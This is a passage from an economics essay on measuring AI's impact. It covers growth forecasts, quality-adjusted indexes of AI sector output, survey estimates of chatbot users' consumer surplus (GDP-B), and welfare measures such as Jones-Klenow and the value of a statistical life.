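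The projections changed between versions. In January 2026 Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 and found that income would be 19 percent above trend in 2060. The slow scenario has changed little since, but in a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) raised the fast scenario's growth rate for 2040 to 13 percent. The least certain input is the historical pace of automation. Jones and Tonetti estimated it by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when, and they call this their "heroic measurement". If the true pace was half their estimate, the 3.6-point gap for private business shrinks to 0.1 points.

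*Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*, a post on the blog Bayesian Investor (2026), challenges the forecast on different grounds. It predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity hardly matters once the remaining weak links no longer involve human labour. Growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model after machines take over the last human tasks, so the dispute is mostly about when that will happen. Recent progress in AI is better evidence about cognitive tasks than about rewiring old buildings or looking after a confused patient at night, two tasks that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

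This dispute doesn't involve new products. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed set of tasks and treat inventions as better ways of doing them. Their model therefore leaves out both the mechanism that slows growth in Trammell's examples and the possibility that new products would speed growth up.

### Robots that build robots

The simplest argument for explosive growth starts with robots that can make everything, including more robots. Suppose there are K robots, and each could build A new ones in a year. If the economy devotes a fraction s of its output to building robots, it adds sAK of them a year, so the number of robots and output both grow at the rate sA. This growth would be exponential even with no further technical progress. If the robots also get faster at building each other, the growth rate rises until A reaches its physical limit.

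Trammell looks to biology for a rough idea of that limit. Some octopuses can multiply 250,000-fold in a year, and he thinks robots with long, specialised supply chains could probably do better. If a fifth of output went into new robots, A = 250,000 would mean growth of 5 million percent a year, over a million times today's rate. Octopuses can multiply this fast only while they have enough food and space. Robots would face similar limits, though perhaps only after a period of very rapid multiplication.

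He gives a second argument that doesn't depend on copying. If robots do everything a hundred times as fast as people, they could produce the next thousand years of inventions and new products in ten years. This would speed up the whole sequence of goods in his continuum example, which would also raise measured growth. But adding more robots may not speed up some research, and robots might take technology in a different direction than people would have chosen.

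Trammell finds both arguments powerful, but neither guarantees fast GDP growth. Inferring GDP growth from growth in robots requires assuming homothetic preferences, meaning that at fixed prices people spend the same share of their income on each good however rich they are. Without that assumption, people might shift their spending towards goods made by machines that multiply slowly, or towards goods made by machines that multiply quickly.

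In August 2026 he gave roughly a 1 in 3 chance that something in fixed supply would permanently hold GDP back before growth had risen more than tenfold. His candidates include natural resources, unspoilt beaches, historical artefacts and the human touch. If beaches were the limit, banning people from renting them out would make GDP growth explode again, because beaches would no longer take up a share of spending, but the ban would make people worse off.

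If nothing of this kind holds GDP back and machines do everything, Trammell's central guess is that growth peaks six or seven orders of magnitude above today's rate. His middle 50 percent range runs from 1 to 12 orders of magnitude, which leaves a 1 in 4 chance of a peak no more than ten times today's rate. Altogether, the chance that growth never rises more than tenfold is 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the chance that it peaks more than a trillion times higher than today is 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6.

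These are one economist's judgements, and Trammell says he is better at producing insights than at weighing them. Two-thirds of the probability he gives to slow growth comes from goods in fixed supply, which is close to Baumol's argument. Only the remaining third, a 1 in 6 chance overall, covers cases like the string quartets, along with regulation and slow adoption. The world economy now grows about 3 percent a year, so a tenfold rise in that rate would reach the 30 percent that forecasters often use to define transformative AI. Even if machines can do everything and nothing in fixed supply limits growth, Trammell's odds imply a 1 in 4 chance that growth never passes that threshold.

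## How to measure the AI sector's own output

If GDP can grow slowly while technology advances quickly, a forecaster might prefer to measure AI production directly. In *Measuring the AI Economy*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that spending on AI computing in the United States rose about 2.4-fold in 2024 and again in 2025, while the AI sector's quality-adjusted output rose more than twentyfold each year. Most of the gap comes from their choice of deflator.

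### From electricity to spending

AI companies rarely publish how much computing they do, but for a given mix of chips, computing is proportional to electricity use. Korinek and McKelvey therefore start from estimates of the electricity used by American AI data centres and work out how many hours the chips must have run. Epoch AI, which supplies much of their chip data, estimates a site's power needs by multiplying the number of chips by their rated power, by 1.82 for the other parts of each server, and by a further factor for cooling and other overheads. If a chip is rated at 700 watts and the overheads add a fifth, it needs about 1.5 kilowatts in total, so a gigawatt-hour is enough for about 650,000 chip-hours.

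The next step is to multiply the hours by the rent for each type of chip. At $2 an hour, 650,000 hours would cost $1.3 million. Korinek and McKelvey apply these rents even to chips that companies own, much as national accountants estimate rents for owner-occupied homes. They express total capacity as an equivalent number of H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
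| Spending on AI computing | $36.9bn | $90.5bn | $219.2bn |
| Growth in spending | | 145% | 142% |
| Capacity (million H100-equivalents) | 1.09 | 3.41 | 10.7 |
| Growth in capacity | | 212% | 214% |
| Spending per H100-equivalent | $33,900 | $26,500 | $20,500 |

Capacity grew faster than spending because newer chips do more computing per dollar. The spending figures are calculated using a constant rent for each type of chip, so if rents on older chips fell, spending grew more slowly than the table shows. As a check, Korinek and McKelvey made a second estimate from worldwide chip sales. It gives spending growth of 166 percent in 2025, fairly close to the American figure, but 291 percent in 2024, twice the American figure for that year.

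### From spending to quality-adjusted output

AI companies use computing mainly for inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, and for training, which here includes research on new models. Korinek and McKelvey assume that half of the computing goes to each.

Korinek and McKelvey take their inference prices from Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, who collected them from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Sellers charge per token, a fragment of text about the length of a word. Korinek and McKelvey sort models into tiers by benchmark score, find the cheapest model in each tier every month, and chain the monthly changes with a Fisher index. At fixed capability, the price of a token falls 97 percent a year, or by a factor of 35. But models' answers also get about 2.2 times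 longer each year, so the price of an answer falls by a factor of about 16 (35 ÷ 2.2), or 94 percent.

In 2025, spending on inference rose 2.42-fold while the price fell to a sixteenth, so output rose about 39-fold (2.42 × 16). For training, Korinek and McKelvey multiply the growth in physical computing (3.14-fold) by the gain from better algorithms, which are estimated to cut the computing needed to train a model of a given ability by about two-thirds a year. Training output therefore rises almost ninefold.

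The combined index of inference and training grew 2,290 percent in 2024 and 2,271 percent in 2025. Each figure is a simple average of the two components' growth rates, which amounts to weighting them at old prices. A Fisher index of the same components would grow by about 1,750 percent a year.

### Why little of this reaches GDP

Most AI output is an intermediate input, and GDP counts only final goods and services. Suppose a law firm buys $1 million of AI services and sells $10 million of advice to households. The next year it spends the same amount on AI, gets 16 times as much at constant quality, and sells the same advice. At the first year's prices, the AI company's output rises to $16 million, and the law firm's contribution to GDP falls from $9 million to minus $6 million. Real GDP is $10 million in both years. A better deflator for an intermediate input moves growth from one industry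 to another without changing the total. GDP rises only if the law firm produces more or better advice and statisticians detect the improvement.

Some AI output is final: household subscriptions, exports, and training, which fits the existing treatment of research as investment. For these, the deflator does affect GDP, and official deflators fall far more slowly than 94 percent a year. Korinek and McKelvey note that even in semiconductors, agencies regard quality-adjusted price falls of 20 to 30 percent a year as exceptional. Barbarino, Diercks and Miran (2026) report in *Measurement of “Computer Software and Accessories” Inflation* that the official price index for consumer software fell an average of 5.3 percent a year over 25 years.

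That software index uses a matched-model method, in which price collectors track the same product from month to month and make no explicit adjustment for quality. The method works if sellers discount an old version when a better one comes out. But according to Demirer and colleagues, most proprietary AI models keep their launch price for as long as they are sold, and the next version often launches at a similar price, so a matched-model index records almost no change.

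The software price index has recently moved the other way, rising at an annual rate of 73 percent from November 2025 to March 2026. Barbarino and colleagues attribute between a tenth and a quarter of this rise to flash drives and other blank media, which are included in the index and became more expensive as data centres bought up memory chips. They suspect that some of the rest is mismeasurement. If a company raises its subscription price because customers are using its AI features more, statisticians record the increase as inflation and don't count the extra use in real output.

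Statisticians also have trouble identifying AI in the national accounts at all. The American tables distinguish three kinds of powered circular saw blade for woodworking, but Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026), who work at BEA, say in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* that no product category covers AI alone. They expect that changing government surveys to isolate AI would take many years. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS 2026) lists relevant product categories and sets out a plan in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, but it has not yet produced the account.

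To see how much better statistics could add, suppose that all AI output is final and grows 21-fold in a year, while spending on it rises from $90.5 billion to $219.2 billion. Suppose also that nothing else changes in a $29.3 trillion economy, roughly the size of the United States in 2024.

| Method | Percentage points added to growth |
|---|---|
| Start-of-year prices | 6.2 |
| End-of-year prices | 0.7 |
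| Fisher index, one yearly step | 3.4 |
| Fisher index, four quarterly steps | 1.6 |

Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound is 2 percentage points for 2024 and 4 for 2025, assuming that quality improvements pass directly into final output. Putting their full growth rate for 2025 into the yearly Fisher calculation gives 3.8 points, close to their bound. But even this bound appears too high, because a Fisher index is unreliable when prices change this much between measurements. In the last row, which uses quarterly steps and assumes that prices and quantities change steadily, the contribution is less than half as large.

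### An island of machines

AI is hard to see in national accounts, so Korinek and McKelvey propose separate accounts for what they call "AI GDP". They imagine every data centre and AI laboratory on an island that sells AI services to the human economy on the mainland and buys electricity and labour from it. These accounts make AI's output visible because an island's exports count towards its GDP even if the mainland uses them as intermediate inputs. Training counts as investment. New chips do too, but the island imports them, so on net they add nothing to its GDP.

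| $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 18.5 | 45.2 | 109.6 |
| AI services | 27.7 | 67.8 | 164.4 |
| Minus electricity | 2.3 | 5.9 | 11.9 |
| Minus labour | 1.9 | 4.7 | 11.3 |
| AI GDP | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |

Several rows depend on rules of thumb that put sales of AI services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them and the labour needed to build and run those services at 10 percent of that cost. The total for 2025 is about as large as the revenue of American passenger airlines.

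Real AI GDP is much harder to interpret. Korinek and McKelvey find that it grew about 27-fold in each year, which puts the 2025 figure at $31.2 trillion in 2023 dollars, more than the American economy produced in 2024. At 2025 prices, the island's 2023 output would be worth less than $2.5 billion, while the electricity and labour used to produce it would still cost about $4 billion if their prices had not changed, so real AI GDP in 2023 would be negative. Chaining hides this problem. The dollar levels are not meaningful, though the growth rates still are over short periods.

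### Does a benchmark point have a fixed value?

The 94 percent fall is calculated as if two models with the same benchmark score were the same product, but buyers don't treat them that way. Demirer and colleagues found that open-source models cost about 90 percent less than proprietary ones with equal scores, yet handled only a minority of tokens for most of 2025. Some buyers may distrust open models for no good reason, but others have presumably noticed differences that benchmarks miss. An index that follows the cheapest model in each tier therefore includes savings that many buyers never make.

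*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) uses the list prices of all models on sale to estimate how price varies with capability each month. At constant capability, the price per token fell about 40 percent a year between January 2025 and July 2026, while the price of matched models fell 7 percent. Zhu also cites Emberson and Roodman, who found that the lowest price for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 13 each year. The periods and methods differ, but applying each price fall to the same 2.42-fold rise in spending shows how much estimated output growth depends on the deflator.

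| Deflator | Yearly fall in price | Growth in inference output |
|---|---|---|
| Official consumer software index | 5.3% | 2.6-fold |
| Matched AI models (Zhu) | 7% | 2.6-fold |
| All models, adjusted for capability (Zhu) | 40% | 4-fold |
| Cheapest route to a given performance (Emberson and Roodman) | 92% | 31-fold |
| Cheapest model in each tier (Korinek and McKelvey) | 94% | 39-fold |

The 40 percent figure is uncertain. Six of the nine benchmarks that Zhu could test worked differently for models released in different years, perhaps because the questions were in the newer models' training data. Removing those six left the ranking of models almost unchanged, but under one method it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 53 to 30 percent. A price index depends on how much better one model is than another, and benchmarks that rank models in the same order can give very different estimates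 of that gap. Zhu's data also can't show whether the price of a completed task, which matters more to buyers than the price of a token, rose or fell.

The blog Conversable Economist objects that buyers may value extra speed and power less and less, so a twentyfold rise in quality-adjusted output need not be a twentyfold rise in value. This objection is right about the AI index taken alone. It matters less for real GDP, which weights AI by its share of spending, because that share stays small if buyers have little use for more speed and power.

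The assumption that computing is split equally between training and inference matters less. If inference took 30 percent of computing in 2025, the combined index would have grown by about 1,700 percent, and at 70 percent it would have grown by about 2,900 percent. A changing split would have a larger effect on the estimate for inference alone, which would have grown 58-fold if inference's share had risen from 40 to 60 percent during 2025. Korinek and McKelvey also assume steady profit margins, because they measure spending from the cost of computing but deflate it with selling prices. If companies cut prices by accepting thinner margins, the index overstates growth.

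### What a forecaster can infer

Estimates of spending and capacity are the most useful for forecasting, because they need no judgement about quality. Korinek and McKelvey's output index measures how quickly AI could affect the economy, as they acknowledge, but does not measure how much people use it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence for the Federal Reserve and found only small effects on aggregate productivity so far, with most firms using AI lightly or not at all. Moll and Imas (*Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, 2026) believe that an explosion in capabilities is already under way, but still consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, partly because growth that fast would require people to keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates.

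A forecaster who uses a quality-adjusted index has to keep the same deflator throughout. If falling prices caused all the growth in inference, Korinek and McKelvey's figures imply that output rises about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent fall in price, while Zhu's 40 percent price fall implies about 2.7 percent. Each response reproduces the observed growth in spending when paired with the price fall it was derived from, but combining Zhu's response with Korinek and McKelvey's price fall would predict that output grows almost 2,000-fold in a year. Demirer and colleagues estimate a response just above 1 percent, but they compared sellers of the same model over short periods, which is weak evidence of how a whole economy responds over years.

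Korinek and McKelvey expect the link to GDP to strengthen if AI begins to replace workers on a large scale. Buyers would then compare AI's price with wages instead of with the price of last year's model, the price might stop falling, and spending would grow almost as fast as output. Their own series could not show this change because it applies the same trend in inference prices to both years. Zhu's main index was flat between January and July 2026, but this could easily be a gap between model releases, since half of the index's total decline came in two months of 2025 when new models arrived.

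## How to estimate the surplus from AI

Output indexes value an AI model by its price or benchmark scores. To estimate surplus, economists have to find out what users would lose without the model. They can infer this from sales when a product has a price, but most people who use chatbots pay little or nothing for them. The estimates for AI therefore come from asking users how much money they would accept to go without chatbots.

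### Products with a price

A demand curve fitted to sales data predicts how much people would buy at prices no one has charged. The curve can be wrong if shops raise prices when demand is strong, because higher prices then appear to increase sales. New products also have no price before their launch. In 1940 the economist John Hicks proposed using the lowest price at which no one would have bought the product. *Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) calls this the virtual price. In the translation market described earlier, it is $100, the price at which the last customer drops out.

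Hausman calculated the virtual price of Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a breakfast cereal launched in 1989. He estimated demand for cereal as a whole, then for segments such as children's cereals, then for each brand within a segment. From the brand's demand curve he found the virtual price, and he worked out how much extra income people would have needed at that price to be as well off as they were with the new cereal. The virtual price was about twice the actual one. If demand is a straight line, consumer surplus is roughly the triangle

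½ × (virtual price − actual price) × quantity,

which in this case is half of what people spent on the cereal. That is a lot for a product so similar to the Cheerios already on the shelf. Hausman concluded that the official price index for cereal might be about 25 percent too high because it ignored the gains from new brands.

New products can also affect the prices of old ones. General Mills, which makes Cheerios, could charge more for its existing brands after the launch, because some of the customers who stopped buying them would switch to its new cereal instead of a rival's. Allowing for this reduced the estimate of consumers' gain by 15 percent.

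The virtual price lies on a part of the demand curve that no one observes, so any estimate of it depends heavily on the curve's assumed shape. Under one common formula, which assumes a constant elasticity of substitution, the virtual price is infinite. Hausman's ratio also can't be applied to a free chatbot, because doubling a price of zero gives a virtual price of zero.

### Asking people to go without

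The alternative is a choice experiment, in which researchers offer each person a randomly chosen sum to give up a product for a month. If 30 percent of the people offered $50 refuse, then about 30 percent of users value a month's access at more than $50. Plotting the share who refuse against the size of the offer gives a demand curve, and the area under it is the average willingness to accept. This average is net of the price, because someone who gives up a $20 subscription saves the $20 and takes that into account when deciding.

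In *GDP-B*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023) offered 2,885 American Facebook users amounts from $1 to $1,000 to give up the site for a month. They carried out the choice of one participant in every 200 and checked that those who had taken the money stayed off Facebook for 30 days. The median user wanted $42.17 to give up Facebook for a month. In a smaller study of smartphone cameras, they covered the lenses of selected Dutch students' phones with signed tape that broke if peeled off.

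Researchers can also use real money to measure willingness to pay. In *PRISM-X* (2026), participants talked to four AI assistants and stated the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid was at least the cost of providing it could buy the subscription at that cost. The bid decides whether a person buys but doesn't affect the price, so people do best by bidding what the subscription is worth to them. Someone who values it at £5 but bids £3 will miss a bargain if the cost is £4, and if they bid £8 instead, they may have to pay £7.

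### GDP-B

GDP-B is GDP plus an estimate of the benefits that people get from new and free goods. The simpler of its two versions adds the compensation users would need to nominal GDP, then removes inflation:

GDP-B growth factor = (Y₁ + m₁N₁) ÷ (Y₀ + m₀N₀) ÷ P.

Y is nominal GDP in the earlier year (0) or the later one (1), m is the yearly compensation per user, N is the number of users and P is the growth factor of the GDP deflator. Facebook did not exist in 2003. By 2017 it had 202 million American users, and the median valuation was $506 a year, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues added $102 billion to that year's GDP of $19.39 trillion. This raised their estimate of real GDP growth over the 14 years from 28.82 to 29.50 percent, or by about 0.05 percentage points a year.

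The second version treats Facebook as Hausman treated the cereal and needs a virtual price for 2003. Brynjolfsson and colleagues considered three ways to choose this price, and the three give very different results.

| Method | Virtual price per year (2003 dollars) | Percentage points added to growth, 2003–17 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the median valuation, as for the cereal | $780 | 0.3 |
| Line fitted to the responses, leaving out the $1 and $1,000 offers | $2,152 | 1.5 |
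| Line fitted to all responses | $8,126 | 6.8 |

They preferred the middle figure, which adds about 0.11 points a year. But leaving out two of the twelve offers reduces the estimate by more than three-quarters, so GDP-B is far less precise than GDP. Even perfect survey answers would not remove the path dependence that Trammell describes.

### What chatbots are worth to their users

The main evidence on AI comes from two surveys of American generative AI users by Brynjolfsson and four colleagues at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, with 1,491 respondents in July 2025 and 1,908 in March 2026. The researchers asked each person whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month in exchange for a randomly chosen payment of $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 or $500. They fitted a curve to the answers, took the area under it up to $500 as the average monthly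 valuation, and multiplied that by the number of users and by 12.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Americans aged 18–64 | 205.8m | 206.3m |
| Share using generative AI | 48% | 56% |
| Users | 98.8m | 115.3m |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116.2bn | $172.3bn |

For 2026 the calculation is $124.50 per user per month × 115.3 million users × 12 months = $172.3 billion. Higher valuations alone would have produced about $31 billion of the $56 billion increase, and new users alone about $19 billion. The rest comes from applying the increase in valuations to the new users.

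The further rise to $183 billion by July 2026 came entirely from new users, since the Stanford Digital Economy Lab found that the average valuation fell slightly after March. Assuming a $30 trillion economy, including these totals in GDP-B would have raised its growth by about 0.2 percentage points in the year to July 2026.

Some of the published figures conflict. The 2025 median is $3.39 in one place and $2.27 in another, so the median rose either 3.4-fold or fivefold by 2026. The paper reports 21 percent growth in users, but its figures imply 17 percent. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) puts the earlier surplus at $112 billion, not $116 billion.

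The timing of the data affects the growth rate more. The July 2025 total uses the share of adults who used AI in February of that year. With the August share of 55 percent, the July surplus would be $133 billion, and its growth by March 2026 would be 29 percent instead of 48 percent.

The starting valuation of $98 is also uncertain. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, reports the same average from a survey at the end of 2024, which made offers of up to $400. Joining the shares he gives with straight lines up to $400 reproduces the $98 almost exactly. The two surveys may have agreed by chance, but if the 2025 average also stops at $400, much of the rise to $124.50 comes from the higher limit in 2026. Stopping the 2026 curve at $400 gives an average of about $106, only 8 percent above $98.

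### The highest valuations

The total depends mostly on a minority of users. In March 2026, 12 percent of those offered $500 refused it, and the survey can't show whether they would have wanted $600 or $6,000. The published mean and median imply that the fitted share who refuse an offer of p dollars is about

1 ÷ (1 + (p/11.48)^0.41).

This share falls so slowly as p rises that the area under the curve is infinite, and so is the average valuation unless valuations are capped. The choice of cap therefore largely determines the surplus.

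| Cap on monthly valuation | Mean valuation | Surplus per year |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $64 | $89bn |
| $500 | $124.50 | $172bn |
| $1,000 | $201 | $278bn |

The Stanford team calls the $500 cap conservative because it counts everyone who would want more than $500 as wanting exactly that. But the fitted curve has about 17 percent of users refusing $500, when only 12 percent did, which pushes the estimate up.

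At the median valuation, the 2026 surplus would be $16 billion, less than a tenth of the published figure, but it would have almost quadrupled since 2025. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the median for Facebook to limit the influence of extreme answers. But a total requires the mean, because a few people who gain a great deal add to it. The median better describes the typical user, who in March 2026 would have given up AI for a month for the price of a cheap lunch. In the earlier survey that Collis describes, 44 percent of users offered $1 accepted it.

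### Would people really take the money?

Respondents in the AI surveys knew that no one would pay them or cut off their access. People often overstate what they would pay when no money is at stake, but Collis reports that for Facebook, valuations with real consequences were 3.5 times the hypothetical ones. No one knows whether the same is true of AI, and an experiment would be hard to enforce, because someone who gave up ChatGPT could easily open an account elsewhere.

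Other results from the same research group suggest that the answers are unstable. Brynjolfsson's conference talk *GDP-B* (2025) gave a preliminary median of $25 a month for ChatGPT alone, based on surveys in December 2024 and March 2025. The group's median for all AI tools together was $0.52 in a small survey in December 2024 and $3.39 in July 2025. Losing every chatbot can't be a smaller loss than losing one of them, so the samples or the way people read the question must have differed. Estimates of the total for 2024 also rose, from about $50 billion in a March 2025 interview (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *GDP-B*, 2025) to $97 billion in an August 2025 newspaper article (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

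The choice of willingness to accept, which suits a product that people already have, probably matters too. For something this small, logarithmic utility implies almost the same willingness to pay: someone who spends $50,000 a year and wants $1,494 to give up AI for a year would pay $1,451 to keep it. But surveys regularly find much larger gaps, perhaps because people dislike giving things up or refuse offers on principle. An estimate based on willingness to pay might therefore be well below $172 billion.

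The respondents may also be atypical. They came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 44 percent of them used AI regularly. How often people use AI is the strongest predictor of how much they value it, and regular users' median valuation was $36.90 a month higher than infrequent users'. The Stanford team took the number of users from an outside survey, which corrects for Prolific having too many AI users but not for those users being unusually keen on AI. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out everyone over 64.

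Multiplying the value of a month by 12 to get a yearly figure is also an approximation. The Stanford team suggests that a year without AI might be worse than twelve separate months without it. But when people answered hypothetical questions about Facebook, they valued a year of it at only about ten times as much as a month.

### What the question leaves out

A person who gives up AI for a month still has search engines, books and colleagues, so the survey measures what AI adds to the alternatives available now. That amount will change as other products adapt. If search engines got worse because everyone had switched to chatbots, people would want more money to give up chatbots even if the chatbots had not improved.

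Almost half of respondents use AI for work, and some may fear that giving it up would put them behind colleagues who still have it. Falling behind would be a real loss for each person, but if everyone gave up AI together, no one would fall behind. Work use also creates a problem for GDP-B. If a translator values AI because it helps her earn more, GDP already counts the extra translations she sells, so adding her full valuation counts part of the benefit twice.

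These estimates also leave out producer surplus and effects on third parties. The Stanford team lists addiction and changes in expertise and the rate of scientific discovery among the effects it does not count. Sophia Kazinnik, a member of the team, says that "GDP-B only captures the upside". Addiction is a particular problem for a method based on choices, because someone who wishes they used a product less may still demand a lot of money to stop. In his talk, Brynjolfsson cited an estimate that lack of self-control causes 31 percent of social media use. A survey that asked how much money people would accept to give up social media would count that use as a benefit.

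### Surplus compared with revenue

The Stanford team compares its $172 billion of surplus with $14.2 billion of worldwide consumer revenue from generative AI in 2025, as forecast by the research company Gartner. Users receive 92 percent of the combined total. For 2024, Collis compared $97 billion of surplus with about $7 billion of American revenue and found almost the same share, 93 percent.

Both compare their results with a 2004 study by the economist William Nordhaus, who found that innovators kept only about 3 percent of the total gains from major technological advances in the second half of the twentieth century. Competitors copy an invention, prices fall and customers receive the rest. Customers also gain more from AI than the companies selling it, but the percentages aren't directly comparable. Nordhaus estimated innovators' extra profit, while the AI figures use companies' revenue,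 which also has to cover chips, electricity and wages and may leave no profit.

The comparison also depends on the choice of average. At the median valuation, the surplus is $16 billion, about equal to the revenue. It would be a mistake to estimate the total gain by multiplying AI revenue by 33, because Nordhaus's 3 percent is an average over many technologies and decades, and a company that gives its product away to attract users may earn little however useful the product is.

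### Why surpluses do not add up

Estimates of this kind now exist for hundreds of products, but adding them together can be misleading when the products are substitutes. In his talk, Brynjolfsson reported that the surpluses from 24 categories of digital goods sum to $900 a month, or about 18 percent of average income in the United States. His figures account for substitution within a category, such as between Google Maps and Apple Maps, but not between categories, such as social media and news.

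Adding up the amounts people would accept to give up each product separately can understate or overstate what the products are worth together. Suppose someone has two equally good chatbots, and having at least one is worth $50 a month to them. They would give up either one for nothing, because they would still have the other, so the sum is zero. But they would want $50 a month to give up both. The opposite error occurs with products that are only useful together. If a phone and a data plan are worth $100 a month together but nothing apart, the person would ask for $100 to give up either one, and the sum is $200. Chatbots are substitutes for search engines, and people need phones and internet access to use them, so both errors affect any total that includes all of these products.

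Necessities make the problem worse. A person might give up half their income to keep running water, half to keep electricity and half to keep their medicine, but they can't pay for all three. If asked how much money they would accept to go without one of them, they may not name any sum. Collis says in the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview that people struggle to tell whether something essential is worth $1 million or $10 million to them, and suggests measuring the value of recent improvements instead.

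A better way to value many products is to estimate their effects together instead of adding up separate estimates. Broda and Weinstein (2016) used market data to calculate that Americans would need about 7 percent of their income as compensation for having the range of goods available in 1994 instead of the one available in 2003. Electronics, medicines, prepared foods and household appliances contributed heavily to this figure. But the method relies on prices and sales, which a free chatbot doesn't have.

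## How to estimate changes in utility

Even a perfect estimate of surplus would be in dollars, and an extra dollar may matter much less to someone in 2026 than it did to someone in 1940. To compare how well off people were in the two years, we need to know how much utility they had, but we can infer from their purchases only which options they preferred.

Data on saving and investment aren't enough to measure changes in utility. Trammell points out in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that people's attitude to financial risk shows only how utility varies with spending at one moment, while their saving shows only how the value of an extra dollar changes over time. Suppose the end of a dictatorship adds 10 units to everyone's utility each year, however much they spend. People would have no reason to save or invest differently, though they would all be better off. To measure such a gain, economists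 have to assume more about utility or find other choices that reveal the gain.

### Assuming a utility function

In *Beyond GDP?*, Jones and Klenow (2010) imagine someone about to live a whole life in a country without knowing who they will be. The person's consumption, hours of work and age at death are drawn at random from that country's population. Jones and Klenow define the country's welfare as the fraction of American consumption at which a random American life would be as good as a random life there.

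In the simplest version of their calculation, expected lifetime utility is

U = e × (ū + ln c + v(l) − σ²/2).

Here e is life expectancy, c is average consumption, v(l) is the utility of leisure, and σ is the standard deviation of log consumption across people. Inequality lowers expected utility because a dollar matters more to the poor than to the rich. The constant ū sets the value of being alive at all. Jones and Klenow chose it so that the remaining life of a 40-year-old American is worth $6 million in 2007 prices.

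Their main results use household surveys from 13 countries and death rates by age. In the table, welfare equals GDP per person multiplied by the four factors, apart from rounding.

| | GDP per person (US = 100) | Lifespan | Consumption share of GDP | Leisure | Inequality | Welfare (US = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, 2005 | 67.2 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 1.09 | 1.25 | 91.8 |
| Russia, 2007 | 37.0 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.14 | 20.7 |
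| South Africa, 1993 | 16.0 | 0.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 | 0.75 | 7.4 |
| China, 2004 | 10.1 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 1.03 | 6.3 |

The French lived only 3.5 percent longer than Americans, but this raises their welfare by 17 percent because a year of life is worth several times a year's consumption. They also worked 535 hours a year per person, compared with 877 in the United States. On average, the four western European countries in the sample have 67 percent of American income but 85 percent of American welfare, while all eight non-European developing countries are further behind the United States in welfare than in income. Welfare grew 3.1 percent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, compared with 2.1 percent for income. Longer lives added more than a percentage point a year to welfare growth everywhere except sub-Saharan Africa.

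Welfare and GDP per person have a correlation of 0.98 across the 13 countries, although the typical gap between them is about 35 percent. The correlation is high because that gap is small compared with the differences in income between countries, the richest of which has more than 64 times the income of the poorest. The correlation is weak evidence that GDP would track welfare during an AI boom because, as Trammell points out, possible futures can differ in which goods exist.

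The results also depend on whose utility we use to value lost years. Life expectancy was about 50 in Malawi and 61 in South Africa, yet short lives reduce Malawi's welfare by 32 percent and South Africa's by 43 percent. This is because the formula gives Malawians such low utility that losing a year lowers their welfare only slightly. Jones and Klenow consider this result extreme, and say that valuing the lost years at American utility makes the gap between rich and poor countries much larger. They also assume that everyone has the same preferences, and leave out illness, public safety, political freedom and the environment. Adhami, Bils and colleagues (2025), including Jones and Klenow, extend the method to count population growth as well as growth in living standards.

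For AI, the main weakness is that c is ordinary real consumption. If price indices miss the benefits of a new product, this measure of utility misses them too, unless the product also lengthens lives or frees up time.

### Choosing between centuries

In the comments on Wentworth's post about GDP, a reader proposed measuring utility with imaginary gambles, an approach that goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Suppose someone would be equally happy with a life in 1960 for certain or a gamble with a 60 percent chance of a life in 2026 and a 40 percent chance of a life in 1900. Then

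U(1960) = 0.6 × U(2026) + 0.4 × U(1900),

which means that 60 percent of the improvement between 1900 and 2026 had happened by 1960. We need no prices to calculate this, and it doesn't matter that some goods existed in only one of the years.

These odds compare the sizes of two improvements. To say that life in 2026 is twice as good as life in 1960, we also need a zero point, which is usually death. If someone were indifferent between living in 1960 for certain and an even chance of living in 2026 or dying, they would value life in 2026 twice as much as life in 1960.

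The reader conceded that no one could settle such bets, and that people have very inaccurate ideas of what life used to be like. Respondents would also need to know who they would be in each year. Jones and Klenow handle this by making it random. Gambles on the future would be even harder, because people would have to value products that no one has invented yet.

### Trading money against the risk of death

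People trade money against their risk of death when they choose jobs or cars. Faster, Please!'s *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI* gives the example of workers who demand an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000. Across 10,000 workers, that comes to $10 million for each expected death. This is the value of a statistical life (VSL), the money people trade for a small change in their risk of death, scaled up to one life.

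Trammell and Jones use the VSL to track utility over time. Let W be the utility a person expects from the rest of their life, with death counted as zero, and let M be the marginal utility of a dollar of spending. Accepting an extra risk r of dying costs the person r × W. Receiving m more dollars is worth m × M. A worker who is only just willing to accept the risk must find these equal, so m × M = r × W. Since the VSL is m ÷ r,

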